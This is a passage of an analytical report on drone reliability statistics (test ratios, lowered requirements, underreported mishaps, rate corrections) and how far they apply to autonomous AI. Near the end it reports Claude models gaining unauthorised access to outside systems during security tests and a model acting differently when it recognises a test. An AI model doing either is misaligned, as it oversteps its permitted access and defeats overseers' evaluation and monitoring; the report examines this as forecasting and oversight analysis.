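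The Reaper's figure of 500 hours between critical failures probably came from similar arithmetic. A chart published by NDIA, a defence industry association, shows that a drone needs 468 hours between failures to have a 95 percent chance of completing a 24-hour mission. The Reaper of that period could fly for about 14 hours. It would finish 97 percent of flights that long without a critical failure if it averaged 500 hours between such failures, and 65 percent if it averaged 32.8 hours.

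The clearest results for the Global Hawk concern coverage, the time an aircraft spends on station collecting intelligence. DOT&E's *RQ-4B Global Hawk Block 30 Operational Test and Evaluation Report* (2011) found that three aircraft flying up to three missions a week delivered 42 percent of the coverage commanders had assigned them. For near-continuous operations, the Air Force required an aircraft to be on station 55 percent of the time. The aircraft achieved 39 percent in a seven-day trial and 27 percent in a 30-day simulation with only the spare parts packed for a deployment.

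Parts failed so often that crews cancelled takeoffs and cut flights short, and the spares ran out. DOT&E expected a better generator to add three to five percent to time on station. These percentages can't go in the table of ratios because they combine the failure rate with repair times and the supply of parts. But they may matter more to a commander, who needs to know how often a working camera will be overhead.

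### When the requirement changes

DOT&E judged the Reaper suitable even though its ratio of 15 looks very bad. It did not believe 500 hours was achievable and recommended a value closer to those of similar weapons. Crews said in surveys that the failures had not harmed their ability to carry out missions.

In July 2012 the U.S. Air Force cut the threshold from 500 hours to 19 for the aircraft and from 500 to 224 for the ground station. The earlier result of 32.8 hours would easily meet the new aircraft threshold. A Reaper that only just met that threshold would have a critical failure on about half of its 14-hour flights.

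The Gray Eagle's requirements changed too. In July 2012 its project manager asked to defer the reliability requirements to a later test, and the Army agreed on 16 August, a day before the operational test ended. The results gave the Army some grounds for reconsidering. The unit kept three missions going at once, as required, and its equipment was available 81 percent of the time, just above the required 80. DOT&E concluded that the modelling assumptions behind the reliability thresholds were invalid. The Army lowered the thresholds, and DOT&E's *MQ-1C Gray Eagle UAS* reports how the system did against them in a follow-on test:

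| Gray Eagle part | Required, 2012 | Result, 2012 | Required, later test | Result, later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 100 | 55 | 63 | 67 |
| Ground equipment | 150 | 44 | 42 | 23 |
| Camera payload | 500 | 218 | 300 | 1,146 |
| Radar | 500 | 97 | 89 | 53 |

The new thresholds for the ground equipment and the radar were just below what each had achieved in 2012. Both then did worse than in 2012 and missed even these lower thresholds. The camera improved fivefold to 1,146 hours, though a figure that high may reflect a single failure in the whole test.

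With the revised thresholds and the latest results, the geometric mean of the six ratios falls from 3.3 to about 0.9, so the typical shortfall disappears. Almost all of the drop comes from changes to the requirements rather than to the equipment.

Lowering a requirement can be a sensible correction. If 81 percent availability is enough for the mission and a unit can reach it with an abort every 55 hours, demanding 100 hours between aborts wastes money. But a buyer learns little about what the mission needs from a threshold set just below a known result. The Reaper's change is better supported, since an independent office had called for a more realistic figure, although nothing in DOT&E's summary supports 19 hours in particular. Anyone judging a claim that a system "meets its reliability requirement" needs to know the original requirement, the date of any change and the reason for it.

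### Developmental tests and operational tests

A requirement states what the buyer wants, while a developer's test result is a claim about what the system does. Systems that went through both developmental and operational testing provide better evidence on such claims.

The National Research Council presents a comparison of 44 major Army systems tested between 1995 and 2004. Each system had reliability results from developmental and operational tests, measured in the same way and fairly close together in time. Reliability tended to be considerably lower in the operational tests, where some systems missed requirements they had met in developmental testing.

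The Council gives four likely reasons for the gap. Developmental tests use expert operators and scripted events, and they leave out enemy systems and countermeasures. Some of the system's functions may also exist only as models or simulations in these tests, which may be why faults in the connections between components often appear first in operational tests.

Paul Ellner, an Army reliability analyst, gave the Council the example of a vehicle with a turret. In the developmental test, contractor technicians operated the vehicle while it stood still and drew power from the base. Turret problems made up 8 percent of the failure rate. In the operational test, soldiers drove the vehicle on its own power, and the turret's share rose to 60.4 percent.

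The overall drop in reliability in the second test can't be calculated from these shares alone, but it can be estimated by assuming that the vehicle's other parts failed equally often in both tests. Those parts accounted for 92 percent of the failure rate in the first test and 39.6 percent in the second, so the total rate would have risen by a factor of 92 ÷ 39.6, or about 2.3. The turret's own failure rate would have risen by a factor of more than 17. A developer who quoted only the vehicle's overall result from the first test would have hidden its weakest part, the turret.

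### Reweighting a test to match real use

Part of this gap is predictable when the developer has recorded the conditions in which each failure occurred. Ellner suggested reweighting the results so that each condition counts in proportion to its share of expected use:

predicted rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Here r₁ is the failure rate in the first condition during the test, w₁ is that condition's share of expected use, and so on for the others. His example was a vehicle that spends 10 percent of its test on rough terrain but will face it on 80 percent of its missions.

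Some invented failure counts show the effect. Suppose the vehicle has 5 failures in 100 hours on rough ground and 9 failures in 900 hours on smooth ground. Its test result is 14 failures in 1,000 hours, or 1.4 per 100 hours. The separate rates are 5 per 100 hours on rough ground and 1 on smooth ground, so the predicted rate in use is

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 failures per 100 hours

That is three times the test result, although nothing about the vehicle has changed.

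The prediction is also much less certain than the test result, because most of it depends on five failures. The Poisson interval for those five failures alone gives a predicted rate of anywhere from 1.5 to 9.6 per 100 hours. A developer can narrow the range by spending more of the test in the conditions that will be most common in real use. Ellner called a test "balanced" if its stress per hour closely matches that of the planned missions.

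Reweighting can't correct for conditions that the test left out. When analysts reweighted the turret vehicle's developmental results to match its expected use, the turret's share of failures rose from 8 to 23.9 percent, still far below the 60.4 percent in the operational test. Reweighting could account for heavier use of the turret, but the developmental test included no driving, vehicle power or soldiers at the controls, so analysts had no data for estimating failure rates under those conditions.

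Ellner therefore advised developers to aim above the requirement in developmental testing, since the operational test will bring out new kinds of failure and make some known ones more frequent. He also proposed adjusting a new system's results by the gaps seen in earlier systems of various types, which is the reasoning behind a discount factor. The Council supported the idea and recommended a database for estimating such gaps. It also noted that engineers keep changing a system between tests, so the developmental and operational results may come from different designs. Only comparisons with reliability in the field would show whether the adjusted forecasts were accurate.

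### From critical failures to lost aircraft

The Gray Eagle's 1,090 test hours were enough to count aborts but not to estimate how often the aircraft would crash. Even if the unit lost no aircraft, the 3/T rule would put the upper limit on the loss rate at 275 per 100,000 hours, compared with the Reaper's lifetime rate of 1.6.

The rate of critical failures can't be treated as a crash rate, because most critical failures do no lasting harm. The Reaper had a critical failure about every 33 hours in its initial test, but the Air Force has lost a Reaper to an accident about every 62,000 hours in service. The ratio of these rates is roughly 1,900 critical failures for each lost aircraft.

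That number is too high for a new aircraft because it combines an early test result with a lifetime average. In the Reaper's first 100,000 hours, the Class A mishap rate was 11.5. If about 70 percent of those mishaps destroyed the aircraft, as they did over its whole service life, the Air Force lost one about every 12,000 hours. That is about 380 critical failures per loss.

Many critical failures never endangered the aircraft. A broken radar can end a reconnaissance mission, but the drone can still fly home. If the Gray Eagle's aircraft, ground station, camera and radar ran for about the same number of hours in 2012, only a third of the aborts came from the aircraft and the rest came from the other three.

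Backups handled some of the more dangerous failures. DOT&E's *Annual Report FY2001* (2002) describes a Global Hawk deployment to Australia during which the ground control station lost power twice while the aircraft was flying. Both times the aircraft followed its programmed route by itself while the crew brought a backup generator on line. The sensors also crashed repeatedly during the deployment, and each restart took about 20 minutes, which interrupted the mission but did not affect the flight.

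Spare equipment and skilled people made up for other failures. A full Gray Eagle company has 12 aircraft and five ground stations, so it can often replace whatever breaks. The unit met its operational requirements in the later test, which DOT&E credited to redundancy and short repair times. In 2012, DOT&E had also noted that the company depended heavily on the contractor's maintenance experts. Crews also helped by turning back or switching to another system before a fault became an accident.

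The figures of 380 and 1,900 therefore describe the Reaper together with its crews, backups and technicians. A new system might have critical failures just as often but have no one to take over and no safe fallback, so a much larger share of its failures could end in a loss. Before using critical failures to predict accidents, a forecaster should list what would prevent each kind of failure from causing an accident.

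### How test verdicts compared with service

DOT&E judged the Predator neither effective nor suitable in 2001, although the aircraft had been in use for years and seemed to be doing well. According to DOT&E's annual report, this was because commanders in the field gave the Predator only missions within its known limits, and crews had found ways around many of its faults, though these were often cumbersome. In the test, DOT&E held it to every mission in the requirements.

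By that standard the Predator had serious problems. It needed preventive maintenance every 19.4 hours on average, although continuous coverage required flights of at least 20 hours. DOT&E estimated that it could be on station 60 percent of the time at 400 nautical miles, compared with the required 75 percent. The Air Force's testers found much the same limitations but called the Predator effective and suitable, with reservations.

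The test was not harsh in every respect, either. Crews flew over ranges where they routinely trained, so they faced little tactical uncertainty. Bad weather and range restrictions cut the flying to nearly half of what the testers had planned. A safety concern kept the wings with anti-icing equipment from being flown, so the weather limited the test more than it later had to.

A later version of the Reaper, the Block 5, had a similar history. DOT&E's *MQ-9 UAS* judged it neither effective nor suitable after a follow-on test that ended in September 2016. Inside Defense reported that both the aircraft and its new ground station often aborted missions and broke down. According to DOT&E, the Air Force fielded the two together in May 2017 and was flying them in combat a month later.

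The Reaper fleet's Class A mishap rate was 0.6 per 100,000 hours in fiscal 2018. Older models flew some of those hours, so the rate is weak evidence about the Block 5 alone. But the fleet had few accidents while it was adding Block 5s, which had a poor test record. The Block 5's new generators could make it less likely to crash even if its missions still failed too often.

Test results for an early model can understate the reliability of later ones. In a 1999 test, the ground equipment of the Patriot PAC-3 missile defence system had critical failures at 3.4 times the permitted rate. A year later the figure was 1.7 times, and preliminary results in 2001 showed another significant improvement. The Predator's reliability also rose quickly in the first months of its 1996 deployment, but improved only slightly after that. The Gray Eagle's ground equipment did worse in the second test than in the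 first, so a forecaster shouldn't assume improvement without a specific reason.

Operational tests are also too short to reveal many problems caused by material fatigue, ageing or the environment. The National Research Council therefore recommended that the Pentagon track how systems perform after testing and use the results when buying more of the same systems. Without such records, the step from operational test to service is the hardest of the three to measure.

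### Less independent testing since 2025

All the ratios above depend on DOT&E having watched the tests and published the results, and it is now less able to do either. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office that he said would remove redundant work and save $300 million a year. The office went from 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The number had risen to 45 by September 2025, Military Times (2026) reported.

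In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects of the cuts. It found that DOT&E staff had taken on more programmes, including some outside their expertise, and had gone about two months without ready access to test data. GAO counted 14 posts in the group that covers air warfare before the cuts, 4 just after them and 6 in January 2026.

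DOT&E's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes had finished testing or been cancelled, so staff cuts don't explain the whole drop. Coverage is thinnest for weapons bought through a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition, with only 15 of about 110 such efforts on the list in February 2026. DOT&E staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid some operational testing. They also warned that weapons might reach troops with undocumented faults, although GAO did not identify a case of this.

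The results have also become harder for the public to get. On 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that readers now need a Defense Department access card to use the collection. A defence official said that adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of US military weaknesses from the reports. Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross replied that the law requires an unclassified version. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, found in August that many of the files were still online at their old addresses, and it has posted its own links to them.

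The older figures therefore remain available, but comparable ones for the next generation of drones may never be published. This makes a lack of published criticism harder to interpret. In fiscal 2016, 58 of 83 operational tests and reports revealed problems serious enough to affect DOT&E's verdict, so a system with no published criticism might once have seemed better than most. For a newer system, a buyer first needs to find out whether DOT&E oversaw the test and whether anyone outside the programme has seen the results.

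## Finding what the accident records leave out

The military's accident statistics leave out some failures, as published test reports do. A failure may be missing because the damage cost too little to count, an enemy caused it, or the aircraft still belonged to its manufacturer. Sometimes nobody reports the accident. Most of these gaps make the published mishap rate too low, but a few raise it. Outsiders can check several of these gaps.

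### Thresholds and small drones

The amount of damage that makes an accident a Class A mishap rose from $500,000 to $1 million in 1989 and to $2 million in October 2009, according to the Department of Defense's *Revision to Cost Thresholds for Accident Severity Classification* (2009), and it is now $2.5 million. The increases are meant to keep up with inflation, but each one immediately lowers the count of Class A mishaps, even if the accidents are no different. Between increases, rising repair costs push more accidents over the threshold, which biases the count upward.

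In 2009 the Pentagon was also trying to cut mishap rates by 75 percent from their fiscal 2002 levels within a decade. It therefore told the services to recalculate their 2002 rates with the new thresholds, so that the change in thresholds would not be mistaken for progress. Anyone using a long series of rates should check whether the early rates have been recalculated in this way.

Higher thresholds affect the Reaper's count less than the F-22's, because most of the Reaper's Class A mishaps destroy the aircraft, which qualifies them at any cost. In 2014 The Washington Post's *War zones* reported that 40 percent of the 269 Predators the Air Force had bought had crashed in Class A accidents and another 8 percent in Class B accidents. Counting all the Class B accidents as Class A would raise the Predator's Class A total by only a fifth. Its Class A rate fell by much more than that, from 13.7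 per 100,000 hours in its first dozen years to 4.79 from 2009 on, so most of the improvement was real.

The records have a bigger gap for small drones. The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011) exempts drones lighter than 1,320 pounds from its rule on destroyed aircraft, so a fleet of cheap drones below that weight could have crashes every week and no Class A mishaps.

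Two other rules in the same document lower the count. An aircraft too damaged to be worth repairing does not automatically count as destroyed, so its loss can officially be a Class B mishap. An accident that involves a manned military aircraft does not count as a drone mishap, even if it also involves a drone. In August 2011, a 375-pound Army Shadow hit a C-130 transport plane over Afghanistan and tore open the plane's wing, spilling fuel. A count of drone mishaps under the 2011 definition would leave out that collision.

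The best check is to count aircraft instead of mishaps. Every aircraft that a manufacturer has delivered should be in service, in storage, retired or destroyed, and a list of serial numbers shows how many are in each group. This count doesn't depend on repair costs or mishap classes, but it misses accidents that didn't destroy the aircraft.

### Aircraft that still belong to the manufacturer

The military's accident statistics cover an aircraft only after the military takes responsibility for it. If a new aircraft crashes before its acceptance flight, the crash is classed as a contractor mishap. So is a crash that involves only a contractor's employees and property, which the reporting rules exempt. The rules also exempt "intentional or expected damage" during authorised tests. The statistics generally exclude aircraft that a contractor owns and flies as a service for the military.

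These exclusions make sense for a safety office that wants to track its own units, but they leave much of the test stage out of the record. The Predator's rate of 44 mishaps per 100,000 hours in its earliest recorded use may therefore be lower than its rate during development. A buyer can ask the developer for a record of every aircraft lost since the first prototype flew and the hours flown in that period.

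### Combat losses

The US military lost at least 45 Reapers in its war with Iran between 28 February and 13 August 2026, according to Ynet's *25% of US Reaper drone fleet lost in war with Iran* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report citing three US officials. Accidents destroyed 43 Reapers in the 21 fiscal years from 2001 to 2021.

The wartime flight hours are not public. If Reapers flew as many hours per month as in fiscal 2018, they would have flown roughly 150,000 hours in those five and a half months. That would put the wartime loss rate at 30 per 100,000 hours, about 19 times the lifetime rate for accidents.

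Leaving out combat losses is reasonable for a forecast of peacetime reliability, though an official who has to buy replacements needs to include them. Deciding which losses count as combat losses is harder. The Pentagon counts friendly-fire losses as accidents, but its exemption for enemy action also covers manoeuvres in response to hostile fire or "a perceived hostile threat". A drone that crashes while avoiding a missile that was never fired could therefore be left out of the accident statistics.

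Another US official told the Post that some of the 45 Reapers crashed after their operators lost the communications link, but did not say how many. Such a loss is a mishap if a satellite terminal failed, but arguably enemy action if Iran jammed the link. Investigators may never find out which happened when the wreck is in Iran or at the bottom of the sea.

A few such cases could change the accident rate a great deal. At the base rate of about 2 Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours, a fleet flying 150,000 hours would have three:

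| Link accidents recorded as combat losses | Actual Class A mishaps | Actual rate per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 8 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 13 | 8.7 |

A forecaster who can't settle the doubtful cases should calculate the rate with all of them included and again with none.

The public list of losses is a weak source for this purpose. In May, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) noted that the Pentagon had published no comprehensive assessment, so its analysts worked from news reports and official statements. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9s Over Iran* reports that U.S. Central Command declined to comment on Reaper shoot-downs in March. Scanlon's *US aircraft lost or damaged in Iran war nearly doubles* (2026) reports that the list grew from 42 lost or damaged aircraft in May to 81 in October.

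Part of that growth came from earlier losses that were reported late. The list gained four AH-6 helicopters after the Pentagon's inspector general published a report in September on losses between April and June. The Congressional Research Service was still using the August figure for the Reaper in October, so 45 is best read as a minimum.

Counting the aircraft that remain can also help identify gaps in the loss records. The Air Force had 165 Reapers before the war and about 135 in May, a drop of about 30. The public count of Reaper losses was 24 on 9 April. The other six or so may have been later combat losses, accidents elsewhere or retirements, but the comparison shows roughly how many losses the public count could have missed.

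Anyone who added the combat list to the accident statistics would probably count one aircraft twice. The list includes an MQ-4C Triton, a large Navy surveillance drone, that a Navy document also recorded as a mishap, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Congressional Research Service says 42 U.S. aircraft were lost or damaged*.

### What the military keeps confidential

Safety investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the Pentagon also withholds the investigators' recommendations and their findings on causes. The aim is to learn quickly what went wrong, since a pilot is more likely to admit skipping a checklist item if nobody can use the admission in court. Studies based on public reports will therefore tend to miss some human errors.

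Public reports come from a separate legal investigation, which the Department of Defense requires whenever an aircraft is lost. The investigation is optional for a Class A mishap that only damages government property, unless there is another reason to require it, such as a likely lawsuit or strong public interest. Class B mishaps don't normally require one. Published case studies therefore overrepresent crashes that destroyed the aircraft and include few examples of crews recovering from failures.

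The Washington Post needed a year and more than two dozen records requests to compile its own count of major drone crashes. It found 418 between September 2001 and the end of 2013, 194 of them Class A and 224 Class B. The military withheld even the dates and places of the Class B crashes. In 18 cases it classified the country where the crash happened. The count also leaves out the CIA's fleet of about 30 armed Predators and Reapers.

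A count of only Class A mishaps would miss more than half of these crashes. The Predator had about five Class A accidents for every Class B, so most of the Class B crashes probably involved cheaper drones, many of them the Army's. In June 2013, Army safety officials wrote that the service's drones had crashed at ten times the rate of its manned aircraft over the previous nine months, and that the true rate was higher because commanders were not reporting many of the drone mishaps.

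Some current figures are public. The Naval Safety Command (2026) charts Class A aviation mishaps up to 25 August, with separate counts for manned and unmanned aircraft and confidence limits on the rate. In November 2025, Senator Warren released recent rates for the armed forces as a whole, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force Safety Center has a new dashboard for forecasting each unit's risk, but built it for commanders.

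Published figures can change after release. In November 2025 the Naval Safety Command (2025) reported 14 Class A mishaps for fiscal 2025, or 1.89 per 100,000 flight hours. By August 2026 the count for that year had fallen to 12 and the rate to 1.60. Both versions imply about 750,000 flight hours, so the rate fell because two mishaps were removed from the count. The Air Force revised its figures for fiscal 2011 and 2017 upward, so there is no standard correction for a recent year. It is better to wait for revised figures or to widen the uncertainty interval.

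### The V-BAT's perfect score and its crashes

In July 2025 Shield AI announced that a new version of its V-BAT drone had passed an operational test with the US Coast Guard. The drone scored 100 percent on every key measure in four days of flights from the cutter *Midgett*, according to ASDNews' *Shield AI's New V-BAT Passes Operational Evaluation with USCG* (2025). The result allowed full deployment under a $198 million contract.

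Eleven months later Reuters published Jeans's investigation, *Drone crashes and severed fingers*. Two people with knowledge of the matter told him that crashes during testing or training had destroyed more than 50 of about 200 upgraded V-BATs in Shield AI's own fleet over 18 months. Shield AI did not comment on those crashes. It said that customers had experienced only 10 "operational mishaps" since early 2025, that such mishaps are common for this kind of drone, and that the V-BAT had flown 18,000 hours since 2019.

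All of these figures could be accurate. The test lasted four days, so one V-BAT could have flown at most 96 hours. If it flew all 96 hours without a crash, the 3/T rule gives an upper limit of about 3,100 crashes per 100,000 hours. The test may have shown that the drone could do the Coast Guard's job, but it was too short to show how often the drone crashes.

It is tempting to calculate a crash rate from the Reuters figures:

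50 ÷ 18,000 × 100,000 ≈ 278 crashes per 100,000 hours

Dividing the 50 crashes by the 18,000 flight hours would give six times the rate of the earliest Predators, but the calculation isn't sound because the two figures cover different sets of flights. The crashes happened in 18 months and involved only upgraded aircraft in the company's fleet. The hours go back to 2019, include older versions, and probably include customers' flights.

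The calculation needs the hours that the company's own upgraded aircraft flew in those 18 months, which Shield AI has not published. The result depends heavily on what one assumes:

| Assumed hours for the company's fleet | Reason | Crashes per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | The 18,000 leaves out most test flights | 167 |
| 18,000 | All the hours belong to this fleet and period | 278 |
| 9,000 | Half of them do | 556 |
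| 4,500 | A quarter of them do | 1,111 |

The V-BAT's crash rate is at least 278 per 100,000 hours if the 18,000 hours cover all its flying, but it could be lower if they leave out test flights. Chance adds much less uncertainty, since the Poisson interval for 50 crashes is 37 to 66. Even at the highest rate in the table, a V-BAT would have a 34 percent chance of flying for 96 hours without a crash.

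The share of the fleet destroyed is a sounder figure because it can be calculated without knowing flight hours. A company that loses 50 of its 200 aircraft in 18 months has lost a quarter of its fleet. But a company may fly its test aircraft hard and accept losses that a customer would not, so this share is a poor forecast of a customer's losses.

The customers' 10 mishaps aren't directly comparable with the 50 crashes either. Shield AI's *V-BAT* (2026), an interview with the head of the programme, defines a mishap as any event that involves injury, property damage or a need for repair, and adds that most V-BAT mishaps cause only minor damage. Few of the 10 may have been crashes. Even if all of them were, customers had a lower crash rate than the company if they flew more than a fifth as many hours. The V-BAT may have failed more often when its developer flew it than when customers did, which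 is the reverse of the usual pattern.

The company's other figures don't settle the question. It reports a lifetime readiness rate above 98 percent, but readiness measures how often an aircraft is available to fly, and a destroyed aircraft may drop out of the calculation. It also reports 13,000 missions and an average of more than ten "flight operations" a day since 2019. Ten a day would be more than 23,000 in total, so a flight operation is presumably not the same as a mission. A buyer should ask for the definitions before using either number to calculate a rate.

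Jacob Miller, a former product manager at Shield AI, alleges in a whistleblower complaint that the company falsified or removed data in its internal mishap reports and used the results to help win military contracts. He also alleges that it told the Greek military a V-BAT was flying autonomously when a person was piloting it. Miller says the company fired him for raising safety concerns, and he has sued. Shield AI told Jeans that it could not comment on the litigation, but that it believed the claims "lack merit" and would defend itself vigorously. Whether or not the allegations are true, a buyer can rely less on the company's reports by asking its customers for their own mishap logs.

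A crash count also leaves out near misses. In July 2025, the month of the announcement, two Shield AI employees flew a Cessna near a V-BAT to test its ability to detect other aircraft. The drone failed to detect them and they had to steer out of its way, according to two people who knew of the incident. One employee's young son was on board. Nothing was damaged, so the event would not count as a mishap even under the company's broad definition.

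Official statistics would show very little of this, and all 50 crashes could have happened without adding a Class A mishap to the military's count. A V-BAT costs about $1 million, which falls in Class B under the Naval Safety Command's thresholds, and it is far too light for the rule on destroyed aircraft to apply. Crashes in the company's own fleet would also mostly be contractor mishaps.

### Correcting a rate for missing events

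If a share s of events is missing from a record and the hours are complete, the correction is

true rate = recorded rate ÷ (1 − s)

For a recorded rate of 2 per 100,000 hours, this gives:

| Share of events missing | Multiply by | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 2.2 |
| 25% | 1.33 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 75% | 4 | 8 |
| 90% | 10 | 20 |

As the share of unreported mishaps rises, the correction grows slowly at first and then very quickly. Guessing that 10 percent are unreported when the truth is 25 percent makes little difference, but guessing 75 percent when the truth is 90 percent makes the corrected rate too low by a factor of 2.5. If a quarter of the Army's drone mishaps in 2013 went unreported and the manned record was complete, the true ratio of drone to manned mishap rates was about 13 to 1 instead of 10 to 1.

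Sometimes the hours are missing too, as with a secret fleet whose crashes and flights both stay out of the statistics. If h is the missing share of hours, the formula becomes

true rate = recorded rate × (1 − h) ÷ (1 − s)

The recorded crash rate is correct when the records leave out the same share of crashes as of flight hours. If a hidden fleet flies 10 percent of the hours and has 20 percent of the crashes, a recorded rate of 2 should be 2.25. Leaving out a hidden fleet therefore distorts the rate much less than counting the hours of open flights but not their crashes.

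Analysts can sometimes estimate the share of crashes missing from a record by comparing it with a second, independent list. Suppose a safety office lists 40 crashes, an insurer lists 30, and 24 appear on both. The office has recorded 24 of the insurer's 30, or 80 percent. If it recorded the same share of all crashes, the total is 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50, and 10 are missing from its list. The method depends on the lists being independent, but a spectacular crash is likely to be on both and a minor one on neither, which makes the estimate of missing crashes too low.

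Without a second list, a buyer can work out how much would have to be missing to change the decision:

critical share = 1 − recorded rate ÷ highest acceptable rate

If the recorded rate is 2 and the buyer can accept 3, the decision changes if more than a third of events are missing from the records. That much underreporting is hard to believe for Reapers destroyed in peacetime, because each one costs tens of millions of dollars and leaves a gap in the inventory. It is much easier to believe for $1 million drones that crash on their manufacturer's own test range.

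## Deciding how far the aircraft record applies to autonomous AI

Nobody appears to have published a forecast of AI failures that uses drone mishap rates as its base rate, so applying the aircraft record to autonomous AI is an inference. How good that inference is depends on how closely the two kinds of system resemble each other and on whether the forecaster borrows a failure rate, a rate of improvement or the size of the gap between performance in tests and in service.

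### The nearest attempts

Even in aviation, analysts often do without the accident record. *Data-driven risk analysis of unmanned aircraft system operations* (2022) reports that many studies of the danger drones pose to people below took their accident probability from expert opinion, because there were few real cases and manufacturers did not publish their own estimates. One study assumed a catastrophic loss of control once every 100,000 flight hours. The Air Force has lost Reapers at 1.6 times that assumed rate, and the lowest estimate for the V-BATs in their maker's own fleet is 167 times the assumed rate.

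In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) asks how much riskier a weapon becomes when a human no longer approves each of its actions. He defines risk as the probability that a system stops doing what its operator intended, together with the damage it can do before someone corrects it. He argues mainly from mechanisms and individual failures, which help to show where drones and AI differ.

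Delegation Risk Framework, a website about handing tasks to AI systems, lists one critical failure per 10 million hours for aviation and guesses one per 10,000 hours for current AI, a thousandfold gap. But the aviation figure must describe something like airliners, since the Reaper has had Class A mishaps 230 times as often. The guess for AI is equivalent to 10 failures per 100,000 hours, and the Reaper's mishap rate over its first 100,000 hours was 11.5, so the gap disappears when AI is compared with drones early in their service.

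### What carries over

Some of the drones' troubles came from putting a new machine into use, and would probably recur with any machine.

Users sometimes turn off or remove a system's protections. Skydio's *Reliability dashboard* (2026) covers customers' flights with the X10, a small drone that steers around obstacles by itself. Most of the incidents it lists under human factors were crashes after the pilot had turned off obstacle avoidance, or damage during takeoff or landing. Predator units removed anti-icing equipment to carry more fuel or weapons. Tests with these protections in place would not have predicted the results without them.

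Service also brings conditions that no tester planned for. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22s crossed the international date line and all their onboard computer systems shut down. The aircraft were nearly lost. Everyone knew where the date line was, Scharre notes, but testing had not revealed how the software would react to it. Bolck, Vollenweider and colleagues (2026), in *LINA’s testing infrastructure enables AI to take-off in unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs)*, describe a similar problem with AI that detects and avoids other air traffic but has performed impressively only in controlled settings. Aircraft in managed airspace broadcast their positions, but paragliders, birds and hobby drones do not, so good results with those aircraft don't transfer directly to other traffic. The European Union's aviation regulator has proposed that developers of such AI provide evidence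 from representative operating conditions as well as checks on the design.

The pressure to field early may be stronger for AI than it was for drones. Commanders needed the Predator, so they sent it to Afghanistan in the same year that DOT&E judged it unsuitable. AI developers have another reason to hurry. Bolck and colleagues point out that AI advances within months while aviation certification takes years, so a product could be obsolete by the time a regulator approves it.

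Some faults will also stay hidden until the system is in service because they don't show up every time. Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025), in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, ran more than 5,000 simulated flights of an open-source autopilot in surroundings designed to challenge its obstacle avoidance. In borderline cases, the autopilot could pass the same scenario in some runs and fail it in others. If a scenario causes a failure one time in ten, a developer who tests it once has a 90 percent chance of missing the fault, while a fleet that meets it 1,000 times a day will fail about 100 times.

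### What does not carry over

The mishap rates of remotely piloted aircraft reflect rescues by their crews. An autonomous system must operate without those rescues or have a substitute for them. Scharre distinguishes systems that wait for human approval after each task, systems that a human supervises and can halt, and systems that nobody can halt in time. The longer a fault runs before someone corrects it, the more damage it can do. An AI agent that takes ten actions a minute and is checked by a human once an hour could take 600 actions between going wrong and the next check. Software can do some of this monitoring, but not all of it. In the autopilot simulations, 64 to 89 percent of unsafe moments followed visible wavering in the flight commands, so a monitor that detects wavering would have missed the other 11 to 36 percent.

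Identical software can also fail everywhere at once. The Reaper's generators were a shared weakness, but they failed one at a time over about three years. Suppose 1,000 copies of a program each fail on one day in 1,000. If the copies fail independently, about one fails each day. If a single rare input makes them all fail, all 1,000 fail on the same day and none fail on the other 999. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, but a hospital or a power grid can cope far more easily with about one failure a day.

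Shared faults can also make a clean record misleading. After 500 days without a failure, the developer of this program can report 500,000 days of use by counting each copy separately. The 3/T rule then gives an upper limit of 6 failures per million days of use, although the true rate is 1,000 per million. A program with such a fault has a 61 percent chance of running for 500 days without a failure. Because all the copies meet the fault on the same day, the developer has observed only 500 independent trials.

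Updates can make earlier experience obsolete. The Reaper of 2018 was mostly the Reaper of 2015 with better generators, so the older flight hours were still partly relevant. Skydio's new software release, by contrast, went from about 30 percent of flights in the first quarter of 2026 to more than 90 percent in the second, so by summer few customers were running the software that the older record covered. But a large fleet accumulates new experience quickly. Skydio's customers made nearly 400,000 flights in that second quarter. At one incident per 2,633 flights, the new release would have had about 137 incidents in those three months, enough to estimate its incident rate to within about 17 percent. Frequent updates weaken the evidence more when the fleet is small or the failure is rare.

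A crashed drone leaves wreckage and a gap in the inventory, whereas an AI agent's failure may leave only a log entry. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 141,000 transcripts of security tests by the company's Claude models. The search found three cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. It had missed one group of transcripts, where Anthropic found a fourth case in August, seven months after it happened. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Outsiders can check a count of lost aircraft against serial numbers, but they can check Anthropic's count only if the company lets them search the logs.

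An AI model may recognise a test and act differently, which an aircraft can't do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which the company found signs in 43 percent of transcripts that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this influence a choice. A forecaster can't yet correct for this, because Anthropic has said little about how such awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Watching models in service would help, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

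### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are a closer match in one important way, since software makes the driving decisions. Waymo, the largest operator in the US, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It publishes its mileage voluntarily. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by an institute that American insurers fund, says that other operators do not publish theirs, so nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for Cruise or Zoox.

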